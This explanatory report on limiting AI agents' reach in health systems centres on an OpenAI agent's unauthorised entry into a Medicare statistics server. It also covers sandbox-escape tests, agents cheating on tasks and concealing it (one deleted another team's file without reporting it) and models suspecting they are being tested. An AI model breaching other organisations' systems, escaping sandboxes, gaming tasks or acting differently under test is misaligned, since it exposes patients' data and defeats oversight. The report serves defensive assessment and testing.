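In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a server belonging to Services Australia without a token, password or account. Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The server hosted the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can look up figures such as spending.

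Much of the known detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released through parliament on 23 November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out as a timeline and quotes the email in which OpenAI reported the incident.

### From skin medicines to a government server

The agent was an internal research model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that its task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent struggled to find published figures, then tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5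 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dates the entry to 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time.

The flaw was in the public part of the site that takes requests for figures. OpenAI explained in its email that the server would carry out instructions sent through that part. The server was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it opened its own program files for a visitor who had no right to them.

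The same agent tried both agencies and only one let it in, which a test of its behaviour could not have predicted.

The entry went unnoticed for weeks. Nobody seems to have been watching for this kind of behaviour, which could explain the delay even if the agent did nothing to hide its actions. The passages that Information Age quotes from OpenAI's email describe no attempt at concealment, but confirming that there was none would require OpenAI's full record of the run.

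### What the agent reached, and what the server could have reached

OpenAI's email lists what the agent did on the server. It gives much less information about what else the agent could have done there.

| Part of the system | What the agent did | What was open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Program files and settings | Read portions of them | Unknown |
| Names of files | Obtained a list | Unknown |
| New or changed files | Created a small test file and read it back | Unknown whether it could have altered published figures |
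| Passwords and keys | Accounts conflict | Unknown |
| Patient-level records and personal information | OpenAI found no evidence of access | On separate systems, according to the government |
| Other machines on the same network | No access reported | Unknown |

OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or set up continuing access. These findings are fairly strong evidence about what the agent did, because its commands came from OpenAI's own research systems and the company could review its runs. They are weak evidence about the server, because run records show which files the agent requested but not whether the server would have provided others.

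The accounts also differ on whether the agent wrote files. On 24 September, Albanese said it had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out the same day that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. However, OpenAI's email two weeks earlier had confirmed that the agent wrote one small file. The file was harmless, but it shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it.

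The disagreement about credentials is more serious. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed any. In October, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI said the agent had obtained credentials. OpenAI may have found more as it investigated, or the report may be wrong. A stolen password would let the agent reach every system that accepts it, even after Services Australia repaired the flaw. In either case, the safe course is to replace every password that was in the server's files and settings.

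The government said that the portal is separate from the systems for claims, payments and personal information. This is reassuring, but it only describes the design. "Separate" could mean that no network route connects the portal to those systems, or that the data is in different databases that the same administrator password opens.

When Albanese disclosed the incident, he announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency. The investigation, which was still under way on 20 October, aimed in part to find out "what other government systems were affected", as quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet produced a separate inquiry, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Its executive summary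 plays down the immediate damage and does not say what the server could have reached.

A complete list of affected systems would not answer that question either, because the answer depends on the server's permissions and network routes as they stood on 19 June. Until an investigator examines these and publishes the findings, an outside assessor should write "unknown".

### Eighty-four days to discovery

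The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
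| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know by this date | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the incident public | 97 |

OpenAI found the entry only because its agents' break-in at the software platform Hugging Face in July prompted it to search earlier runs. Services Australia had not found it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the entry might have stayed undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

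*Time to discovery* is the time from the first wrong action until someone who can respond knows about it. In the scribe and messaging examples, the fault continued until somebody noticed, so time to discovery made up much of the time to stop. The Medicare agent's activity on the portal apparently lasted about an hour. Nobody cut off its access, and the activity ended 54 days before OpenAI is first known to have been aware of it.

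The two times therefore limit different kinds of harm. The government says the server could not read patients' records. If it could have read ten a second, the agent could have read 36,000 in one hour, and only detection within that hour would have lowered the figure. But if the agent had left itself a way back in, it could have read a record for each of Australia's roughly 28 million people in under five weeks, seven weeks before Services Australia learned of it.

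Late discovery also left the flaw open to anyone else for at least 12 weeks after the agent used it. Repairs were under way by 14 September. OpenAI's records can't show whether anyone else used the flaw in that time. Only Services Australia's own logs could, if it still had them. If the server had kept logs for 90 days, the entries for 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, six days after staff saw the email and five days before they asked OpenAI for details.

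Up to 54 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. For at least 29 more, OpenAI knew and Services Australia did not. OpenAI's email then sat for the last day and a half in an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it delayed the email because it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account.

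A message naming only the affected page and the kind of flaw would have let Services Australia start repairs in August, and OpenAI could have sent the rest later. One reason to wait is that an early report may be wrong and may waste the recipient's time, but Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information".

The daily inbox check did little harm here only because the agent had already left. If a supplier emailed a hospital about a scribe that was still reading ten charts a second, the scribe would read another 1,278,000 charts during a wait of 35 and a half hours. A health-data company therefore needs an address for urgent security reports that someone monitors at night and on weekends. Its contracts should include that address so suppliers don't have to search a website for it.

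### For the operator, an internet connection is access

This agent had a live internet connection, so it could send requests to any public server. Whether a request got any further depended on other organisations' boundaries, which OpenAI could neither list nor test. An inventory of the agent's permissions would have looked harmless, because its designed scope was to find a spending figure and it had no account at Services Australia.

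The earlier tables therefore understate what happens when a network restriction fails. They count the patient data that an agent could send to any internet address, but the agent could also send requests to those addresses, and a badly protected server may carry them out. If the reminder agent's firewall failed, the agent could disclose 200 appointments, and it might also be able to change files at an organisation with no connection to the clinics. The table needs an entry for other organisations' systems, because a count of the company's own patients does not include them.

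OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and expanded its monitoring. A health-data company may not be able to go that far. Suppose its prior-authorisation agent looks up insurers' coverage rules on their public websites. The company has several choices:

| Connection | What the agent can reach | Would it have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal? |
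|---|---|---|
| Any live website | Every public server, including badly protected ones | No |
| A list of approved websites | The servers on the list | Not if the list included the portal |
| Stored copies of web pages | No outside server | Yes |
| None | No outside server | Yes |

The usual advice is to restrict an agent to a list of approved sites, which greatly reduces the number of servers at risk. This would probably not have prevented the incident. A site can be approved because its information is suitable even if its server is insecure, and anyone drawing up a list for research on Australian medical spending would have had good reason to include the Medicare statistics site.

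Limiting the agent to stored copies of web pages would have kept it out of the portal, because a copy can't carry out instructions. But many useful sites, including this one, produce their figures in response to a visitor's choices, so the agent would have had to report that it could not find the answer or ask a person to look it up. Insurers mostly publish coverage rules as documents, so a company could store copies of those each night and lose very little. The program that fetches them needs a live connection, so the agent must not be able to tell it what to send.

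The number of runs also matters, because an operator that gives every run an open connection should expect at least one to eventually find a server it can get into. OpenAI's search covered billions of training and evaluation runs. By early October, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and had confirmed that agents accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state websites.

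### For the health body, a public website is also a server

Albanese described the portal as containing "non-sensitive Medicare information", which is a sensible classification of what it publishes. But a blast-radius assessment has to start from the server process, the program that answers visitors, because a visitor who can give that program instructions can reach whatever it can reach. The assessor should therefore list the server process's access as they would an agent's.

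The most important thing to find out is how the figures get onto the website. Suppose a health body publishes 500 tables based on the claims of 20 million people. It could calculate the tables elsewhere and copy them to the web server each night. Or the web server could hold a password to the claims database and calculate each table when a visitor asks for it, and the website would look the same. If an outsider gained control of the web server, the first design would expose the 500 tables and any unpublished ones stored with them, while the second could expose 20 million people's claims. The public accounts do not cover how the Medicare portal gets its figures.

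Unpublished tables can be sensitive too. If a table shows that one person in a small town takes a particular medicine, neighbours may work out who it is, so statisticians usually hide very small counts before publication. A health body that keeps the full tables on the same server as the published ones relies on the website to keep them private. SBS News quotes Albanese as saying that the agent accessed non-public files, while OpenAI described what the agent reached as aggregate statistics and internal file names.

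PM&C's review advises agencies to reduce old technology, limit the number of systems that face the internet, and keep moving towards secure, centralised data environments. Fewer public servers would mean fewer ways in. Centralised data may be better protected, but if a public server has a route into it, a single flaw could expose several agencies' data. Copying only finished tables to the public server, through a one-way transfer, removes that route and keeps most of the benefit of centralisation.

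Detecting the agent would have required monitoring the server itself. A statistics website receives anonymous requests all day, so one more would hardly stand out. It is much more unusual for a reporting program to list its own files or create a new one. An alert on either could have reached someone on the morning of 19 June, since Services Australia's security operations centre already worked around the clock.

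### What a reporting deadline would have changed

The PM&C review found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not prompt officials to consider the wider consequences of an accident like this one early enough.

On 10 November, Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations and said the government accepted them all. They include considering mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendations don't create a reporting duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator with "significant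 penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, and legislation could follow in 2027. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and told the parliamentary hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

A law requiring operators to report incidents within 72 hours of learning of them would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the incident. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives operators less reason to look for incidents, unless the law requires monitoring.

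OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its old runs, using about 7,000 specialised processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data. A health-data company has far fewer runs to check, so it could compare each agent's outgoing requests every night with the sites and actions the agent's task requires. It would then usually learn of an entry like this one within a day.

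## Testing the boundaries, and how often agents cross them

A map of an agent's reach can be wrong if a boundary doesn't work as configured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anyone drawing a map from the test instructions would have marked the internet as blocked. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access, but overlooked the set containing the fourth incident.

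### Sending the forbidden requests

The only way to find out whether a boundary works is to send it requests it should refuse. For example, the reminder agent's account can open 50,000 charts, but a record filter and a firewall limit the agent to the next day's 200 appointments.

The company builds a copy of the system with the same software versions, permissions and network rules, and fills it with records of invented patients. A tester then sends each forbidden request from the copy of the agent's server, using an account with exactly the agent's permissions. A test from an administrator's laptop would prove little, because the firewall may treat the laptop differently and the EHR may give the administrator more access.

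A short script should send the requests, without involving the language model. If the tester asks the model to open a stranger's chart and the model refuses, the filter has not been tested.

| Forbidden request | Where to confirm the refusal | What could look like a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chart of a patient with no appointment | The logs of the data service and the EHR | The agent gets an error after the EHR has released the chart |
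| Send a file to an internet address | A server the company has set up outside | The tester mistyped the address |
| Change a chart | The chart itself, before and after | The EHR saves the change and then reports an error |
| Text a patient | The messaging system and a test phone | The message waits in a queue for an hour |

OpenAI likewise advises testers to follow the path to the affected system and confirm the outcome there. The tester should also send some permitted requests, because if the account's password has expired, the EHR will reject every request and a broken filter will seem to work.

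Next, the tester switches off the boundaries in the copy, one at a time and then in pairs. With the record filter off, the script should be able to read every synthetic chart but not send one out. If the route to the internet also opens, the two boundaries share a component that is missing from the map. Four boundaries give 11 settings (all on, four with one off and six with two off), so trying all four requests in each setting means sending only 44.

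The fourth boundary is the receptionist who checks the drafts. The company can test this check by slipping a few faulty drafts into the copy's queue on an unannounced day. The result will be a rate of missed errors, as it was for the doctors who reviewed AI replies to patients, so catching one faulty draft proves little.

### Decoys among the real charts

The copy may differ from the live system in ways nobody has noticed. The company can't send forbidden requests for real patients' charts there, but it can add *decoy records*, charts for invented patients whom nobody has a reason to look up. Each decoy has an identifier from a reserved range, and the EHR raises an alert when anyone opens it. The decoy's phone number and email address belong to the company, so a message to either shows that someone has used data from the chart.

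Suppose the company scatters 50 decoys among the 50,000 charts. If the record filter fails and the agent reads charts in random order at ten a second, it has a 95 percent chance of opening a decoy within five minutes. By then it has read 3,000 charts, far fewer than it could read if nobody noticed until morning.

Decoys are much less likely to catch small or targeted errors. An agent that opens one wrong chart has about a one in 1,000 chance of opening a decoy, and someone searching for a famous patient will probably never open one. The alert should also cover search results, because the Windsor physician collected parents' phone numbers without opening a chart.

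An invented patient used as a decoy might take up a real appointment in a working clinic or distort a count of people with diabetes. The company should exclude the reserved range from scheduling, billing and statistics, but give the decoys ordinary names, because a thief or a capable model may recognise "Test Patient" and avoid it.

### Cutting off the agent against the clock

The earlier calculations assumed that staff could stop the reminder agent in 15 minutes. A drill replaces that assumption with a measurement. A tester makes the agent in the copy read synthetic charts at ten a second, and the staff on call, who do not know the date in advance, have to notice and cut it off. An invented drill might go like this:

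| Minutes | Event | Charts read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent opens its first forbidden chart | 1 |
| 2 | A decoy alert reaches the engineer on call | 1,200 |
| 9 | The engineer decides to cut off the agent | 5,400 |
| 12 | An administrator disables the account | 7,200 |
| 72 | The EHR releases the last chart | 43,200 |

Stopping the agent took 72 minutes, though the staff would probably report 12. The agent had renewed its one-hour token just before the administrator disabled the account, and the EHR kept accepting that token until it expired.

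OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. The tester should therefore save a copy of the agent's token on a second machine before the drill. After the revocation, the tester keeps trying the copy at every service that accepted the token until all of them reject it.

One connection should also stay open throughout the drill. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe systems that check permissions only at start-up, so an agent can keep using an approval after someone has withdrawn it. A drill that tests only new connections would miss this.

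OpenAI recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempt to transfer sensitive data. At least one drill should take place at night, when fewer people are available to respond.

### What to keep, and when to test again

For each request, the company should keep the time, the identity used, the software versions, the request itself and the log entry from the system that refused it. For agents in live use, OpenAI's minimum list also includes who started the task, which approvals it needed and what changed as a result. With these records, an investigator can tell a blocked attempt from a completed one.

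The agent must not be able to alter this evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. When someone asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both.

An agent's own account of what happened is a poor substitute for logs. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

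A test result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. These changes call for a new one:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The account's permissions or the token's scopes | Every forbidden read and change |
| An update to a component that enforces boundaries | All of that component's boundaries, alone and in pairs |
| A new tool, or a new action in an existing tool | The new action, alone and combined with the other tools |
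| A new server or network connection | Every forbidden destination |
| A new model | Possible ways around the boundaries |
| No known change for three months | Everything |

An existing tool can change without the company doing anything. OpenAI points out that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and recommends blocking new actions until someone has reviewed them. The last row of the table is meant to catch unreported changes.

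A new model does not change which charts the account can open, so the script's earlier results should still hold. However, a more capable model may find a route the testers did not think of.

Outside testers may find such routes too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which one employee of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The pilot uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

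### If the agent has never misbehaved

A hospital manager might object that this testing exaggerates the risk. In a year, the reminder agent may have drafted 50,000 messages without once trying to open the wrong chart. Hospitals already give physicians access to far more charts than they need and trust them not to open the rest. If an agent stays within its task, counting every chart it could open may divert money from preventing errors that happen every week.

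The objection is correct that what an agent could reach doesn't predict what it will do. But the agent's clean record comes from a year in which the filter worked, so we can't infer from it what the agent would do if the filter failed. Two sets of tests from late 2026 give better evidence of how agents behave when a boundary is weak or a shortcut is available.

#### A sandbox with a way out

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can use. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of what its models do in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. Each model gets a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish.

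*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Anthropic built 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait might be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. Tasks may stress urgency, but they never instruct or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A stronger outer sandbox protects real systems. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

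Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

By other measures from the same test, Anthropic's newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but used what was there without reasonable justification in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Mythos 5 did the latter in 25.8 percent. For patient data, the broadest measure probably matters most, because an agent that opens an unrelated patient's chart has breached that patient's privacy even if it makes no use of what it reads.

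Anthropic also tried telling the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could access, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission. This reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands before they ran, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. Such instructions are easy to add, so a health-data company should include them, but they don't change what the agent can access.

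#### Cheating on ordinary tasks

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, a security startup, that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

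In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The nearest equivalent in a hospital might be a prior-authorisation agent that clears a backlog by cancelling requests.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports rates on this test for 20 models, and they vary widely. The table shows some of them beside Anthropic's results. It also includes a UK AI Security Institute test, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

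| Model | Conditions | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Weakened sandbox, safeguards off | Use of outside credentials or files | 3.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | The same | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Security challenge, internet on, safeguards off | Unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan's ordinary tasks | Any cheating | 0.8% |
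| Claude Fable 5.2 | The same | The same | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | The same | The same | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The same | The same | 62.8% |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their rates of 4.1 and 3.1 percent measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading.

### What the rates predict for a hospital

In tests under the same conditions, Mythos 5 used outside resources more than 12 times as often as Mythos 5.2. A hospital may therefore change how often its agent misbehaves just by replacing the model. Even the best models sometimes used a route they should not have used.

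None of the rates says how often a hospital's agent will open the wrong chart. In every Siren scenario the sandbox had a weakness and something useful lay beyond it. A hospital's expected number of crossings depends on how often its agent is in that position:

crossings = tasks × share of tasks with an open route and a reason to take it × rate in that situation

The prior-authorisation agent handles 60 orders a day, or 21,900 a year. If one order in 1,000 presents an open route and a reason to take it, the agent has about 22 opportunities a year to cross a boundary. If it takes 3.1 percent of them, it crosses a boundary less than once a year, and if it takes 39 percent, between eight and nine times. If one order in ten presents such an opportunity, the figures become 68 and 854. Gray Swan and Anthropic can't supply the share of tasks with an open route, because it depends on the hospital's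 systems. Boundary tests help estimate that share, and fixing what they find lowers it.

That share can also rise suddenly. If a faulty update removes the patient filter from the scribe that 500 physicians use, the route is open in all 10,000 visits the next day. Even if only 3.1 percent of those visits led to a crossing, there would be 310 crossings that day.

Both tests also leave out attackers. A hidden instruction in a fax could make an agent attempt something it would almost never do on its own, so a low cheating rate is weak evidence of safety for an agent that reads outside text.

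Figures from actual use look much lower. Anthropic reports finding misbehaviour in pursuit of a user's task in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. But a completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one task, so the rate per task could be higher. The figure also excludes any misbehaviour that monitoring missed.

### When the model suspects a test

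Pogorelec reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model crosses a boundary in 1 percent of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 30 percent of all others. If it classifies 90 percent of the testers' cases as likely tests, they will measure a rate of about 4 percent. A hospital where it classifies no cases that way would see a rate of 30 percent.

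Those figures are invented, and suspecting a test may not change what a model does. A model may also suspect a test when it is doing real work. Testers can't easily check either possibility, because they learn of a suspicion mainly from the model's written reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who study whether models can tell tests from deployment, had the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

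An agent can also mistake a real system for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation, but the systems were real. An agent that mistakes a live patient record for test data might handle it less carefully.

Boundary tests mostly avoid this problem because a script sends the requests, so the result doesn't depend on how a model chooses to act. The problem remains for boundaries that involve judgement. A second model that reviews the agent's actions may also respond differently when those actions look like part of a test. A receptionist who knows about a drill will read the drafts more carefully, so the company should not announce the date.

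Boundary tests have a different weakness. They cover only the routes someone thought to try. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026. A company can therefore also let its agent work in the copy with tempting material just outside its boundary, and add every route the agent finds to the map. It doesn't matter much here whether the agent suspects a test, because any route it finds is real. However, a test in which it finds no route is only weak evidence that none exists.

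### Putting likelihood beside reach

The usual way to combine likelihood and reach is to multiply them. For the hospital group with 1.2 million charts, that could give a result like this:

| Fault in the scribe | Estimated frequency | Charts exposed each time | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the previous patient's chart | Three times a day | 1 | 1,095 |
| Loses its patient filter for six hours | Once in 200 years | 216,000 | 1,080 |

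The averages are nearly equal, but the hospital can measure the first frequency within weeks and only guess the second. Even ten years without a lost filter would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the fault happens less often than about once every three years. At that frequency, the average would be around 65,000 charts a year, 60 times the figure in the table. The largest exposures usually come from rare faults, so their averages depend on the least reliable estimates.

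The two outcomes also differ in ways that a single average doesn't show. Staff can apologise to three patients a day and look for the cause, but a hospital that has to notify 216,000 people at once may be dealing with the consequences for years.

The hospital should therefore set a ceiling on reach before it considers likelihood. For example, it might decide that no single fault may expose more than 10,000 charts before staff can stop it. One scribe without a filter could expose 21 times that many. With the combined limit of 1,500 charts an hour described earlier, all 500 scribes together would expose at most 9,000 in six hours.

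The hospital can then use likelihood to decide which faults below the ceiling to repair first. It should record each fault's likelihood as a range and rank faults by the higher end. If it has no evidence, it should write "unknown", because a guess of one in a million would push the fault to the bottom of the list.

Some useful agents may need to reach more charts than any reasonable limit would allow. An emergency department, for example, might need an agent that can open any chart quickly, and a strict limit could delay treatment. The hospital can then require a second, independent boundary, so that charts are exposed only if both boundaries fail, and test both. A named executive should approve the exception for a fixed period, and the approval should state the number of charts that could be exposed alongside the estimated likelihood of exposure.

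## What health-privacy law and security agencies require

A US hospital that caps how much an agent can reach is doing more than the law requires. The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), does not limit how many charts a person or program may be able to open. However, its regulations require several tasks that a blast-radius assessment can build on. The Security Rule covers the protection of electronic records, and the Privacy Rule covers who may use or disclose patients' information and why.

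### What the Security Rule requires

Under the Security Rule, hospitals, clinics, insurers and their suppliers must each carry out a risk analysis, an "accurate and thorough assessment" of potential risks to the electronic health information they hold. These risks include records being wrongly altered or unavailable, as well as disclosed, so the analysis should cover an agent that overwrites operation reports.

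The rule does not prescribe a method for risk analysis. One hospital might write "AI scribe: medium risk", while another calculates that the scribe would expose 216,000 charts in six hours if its patient filter failed. HHS, which enforces the rule, has penalised many organisations for missing or incomplete risk analyses, so the first hospital might struggle to defend its entry. But the rule does not specifically require the second hospital's calculation.

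Under the access-control standard, only "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights may use systems that hold patients' information. An agent is a software program, so the hospital has to decide what rights to grant it. The hospital must also give each user a unique name or number to track what each one does. If a prior-authorisation agent shares a login with six members of staff, the hospital can't tell from the login which of them did what.

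Organisations must also record and examine activity in these systems, but the audit standard sets no deadline for examining it. A hospital that reads its logs once a month could argue that it complies, but a scribe reading ten charts a second could go through all 1.2 million charts in 33 hours.

| Duty | What HIPAA requires | What an assessment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | An assessment of potential risks and vulnerabilities | The number of charts open after each named failure |
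| Access control | Access only for people and programs with granted rights | What a program could open if the check on those rights failed |
| Audit controls | Records of activity, and someone to examine them | Whether the log survives the failure, and the time to stop |
| Minimum necessary | Reasonable efforts to limit information to what the purpose needs | The gap between what the task needs and what the account can open |
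| Supplier contracts | Written promises to protect the information | What one fault at the supplier would expose across its customers |

### How much of the chart an agent may use

The Privacy Rule's minimum-necessary standard requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to what it needs for the purpose. The standard exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment and requests by a provider for treatment, but it still applies to what a hospital's own staff and software read inside the hospital.

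| Step | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|
| The scribe reads a chart to draft a note | Yes, because this is a use inside the hospital |
| The referral agent's letter goes to a cardiologist | No, because a provider receives it for treatment |
| The prior-authorisation agent sends evidence to an insurer | Yes, because the purpose is payment |
| The messaging agent reads a chart to prepare a reply | Yes, because this is a use inside the clinics |
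| The messaging agent tells a patient their own test result | No, because patients may receive their own information |

The hospital must identify which groups of staff need access to information for internal use, and what kinds each group needs. It can give physicians the whole record if it can justify that. The regulation describes these groups as people, so the hospital has to decide where an AI scribe fits. If it groups the scribe with physicians, the scribe gets the same access they have.

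The exception also helps explain why a false claim of treatment can release so much information through a national record exchange. A hospital that believes the claim has no duty under this standard to trim the record before sending it.

### What suppliers owe, and why missing logs cost more

A company that handles patients' information on a hospital's behalf is a *business associate*. The Security Rule applies to it directly, and it must sign a contract that limits how it uses the information. Its subcontractors, such as a company that hosts the language model and receives chart extracts, must accept the same restrictions. A business associate that discovers a breach must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that contracts shorten this limit to 24 to 48 hours.

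None of these duties requires a supplier with 40 hospital customers to tell one hospital how many others share its token store, so the hospital has to ask for that information in the contract.

Under HIPAA, an agent's reach can also increase the cost of an incident. When patients' information is improperly used or disclosed, the organisation must presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor is whether anyone acquired or viewed it. Suppose the reminder agent loses its record filter and reads 9,000 of the 50,000 charts. If the company has no reliable log to identify those 9,000 patients, it may have to notify all 50,000, because it can't show which charts the agent didn't read.

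### The Security Rule proposal is still pending

In January 2025 HHS proposed a much more specific Security Rule. Bourque (2026) explains in *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* that the proposal responded to a rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people. The proposed rule would require organisations to keep an inventory of technology assets and a network map showing how electronic health information moves, and to update them at least every 12 months. Organisations would also have to notify certain others within 24 hours when a staff member's access changes or ends.

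HHS has neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. It now classes the proposal as a "long-term action" and projects a final decision in July 2027 instead of May 2026, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that HHS has not changed its description of the rule, and another firm, Alston & Bird (2026), thinks the rule may still go ahead "in some form". The July date is a planning estimate, and the existing rule remains in force for now, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out.

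HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In November, the EHR Association, which represents EHR suppliers, objected in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. That wording would keep the rule from going out of date, but a supplier could not be sure which standard an investigator would apply.

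The proposed map would give an assessor a good start, but it would not have to show blocked routes. A company drawing its map now should mark those routes, whatever HHS decides.

#### The Privacy Rule changes that HHS did adopt

HHS published a separate set of final changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the US government's audit office. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that organisations then have 180 days to comply, which takes them to mid-July.

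Organisations must give patients their records within 15 days of a request instead of 30, though they can extend the deadline once by 30 days. The new definition of an electronic health record includes imaging, laboratory and billing data. A hospital may want an agent to assemble the copies, and that agent would need access to all the systems that hold this data. If it then sent a copy to the wrong person, it could disclose a patient's entire record.

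The 2021 version of these changes would also have added an exception to the minimum-necessary standard for care coordination and case management, according to the law firm Fenwick. A company should check the final text before letting an agent rely on such an exception. Pennic adds that organisations get extra time to revise some supplier contracts. This is a good opportunity to add limits on tokens and a deadline for cutting off access.

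### What six security agencies advise

The most detailed government advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026), is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

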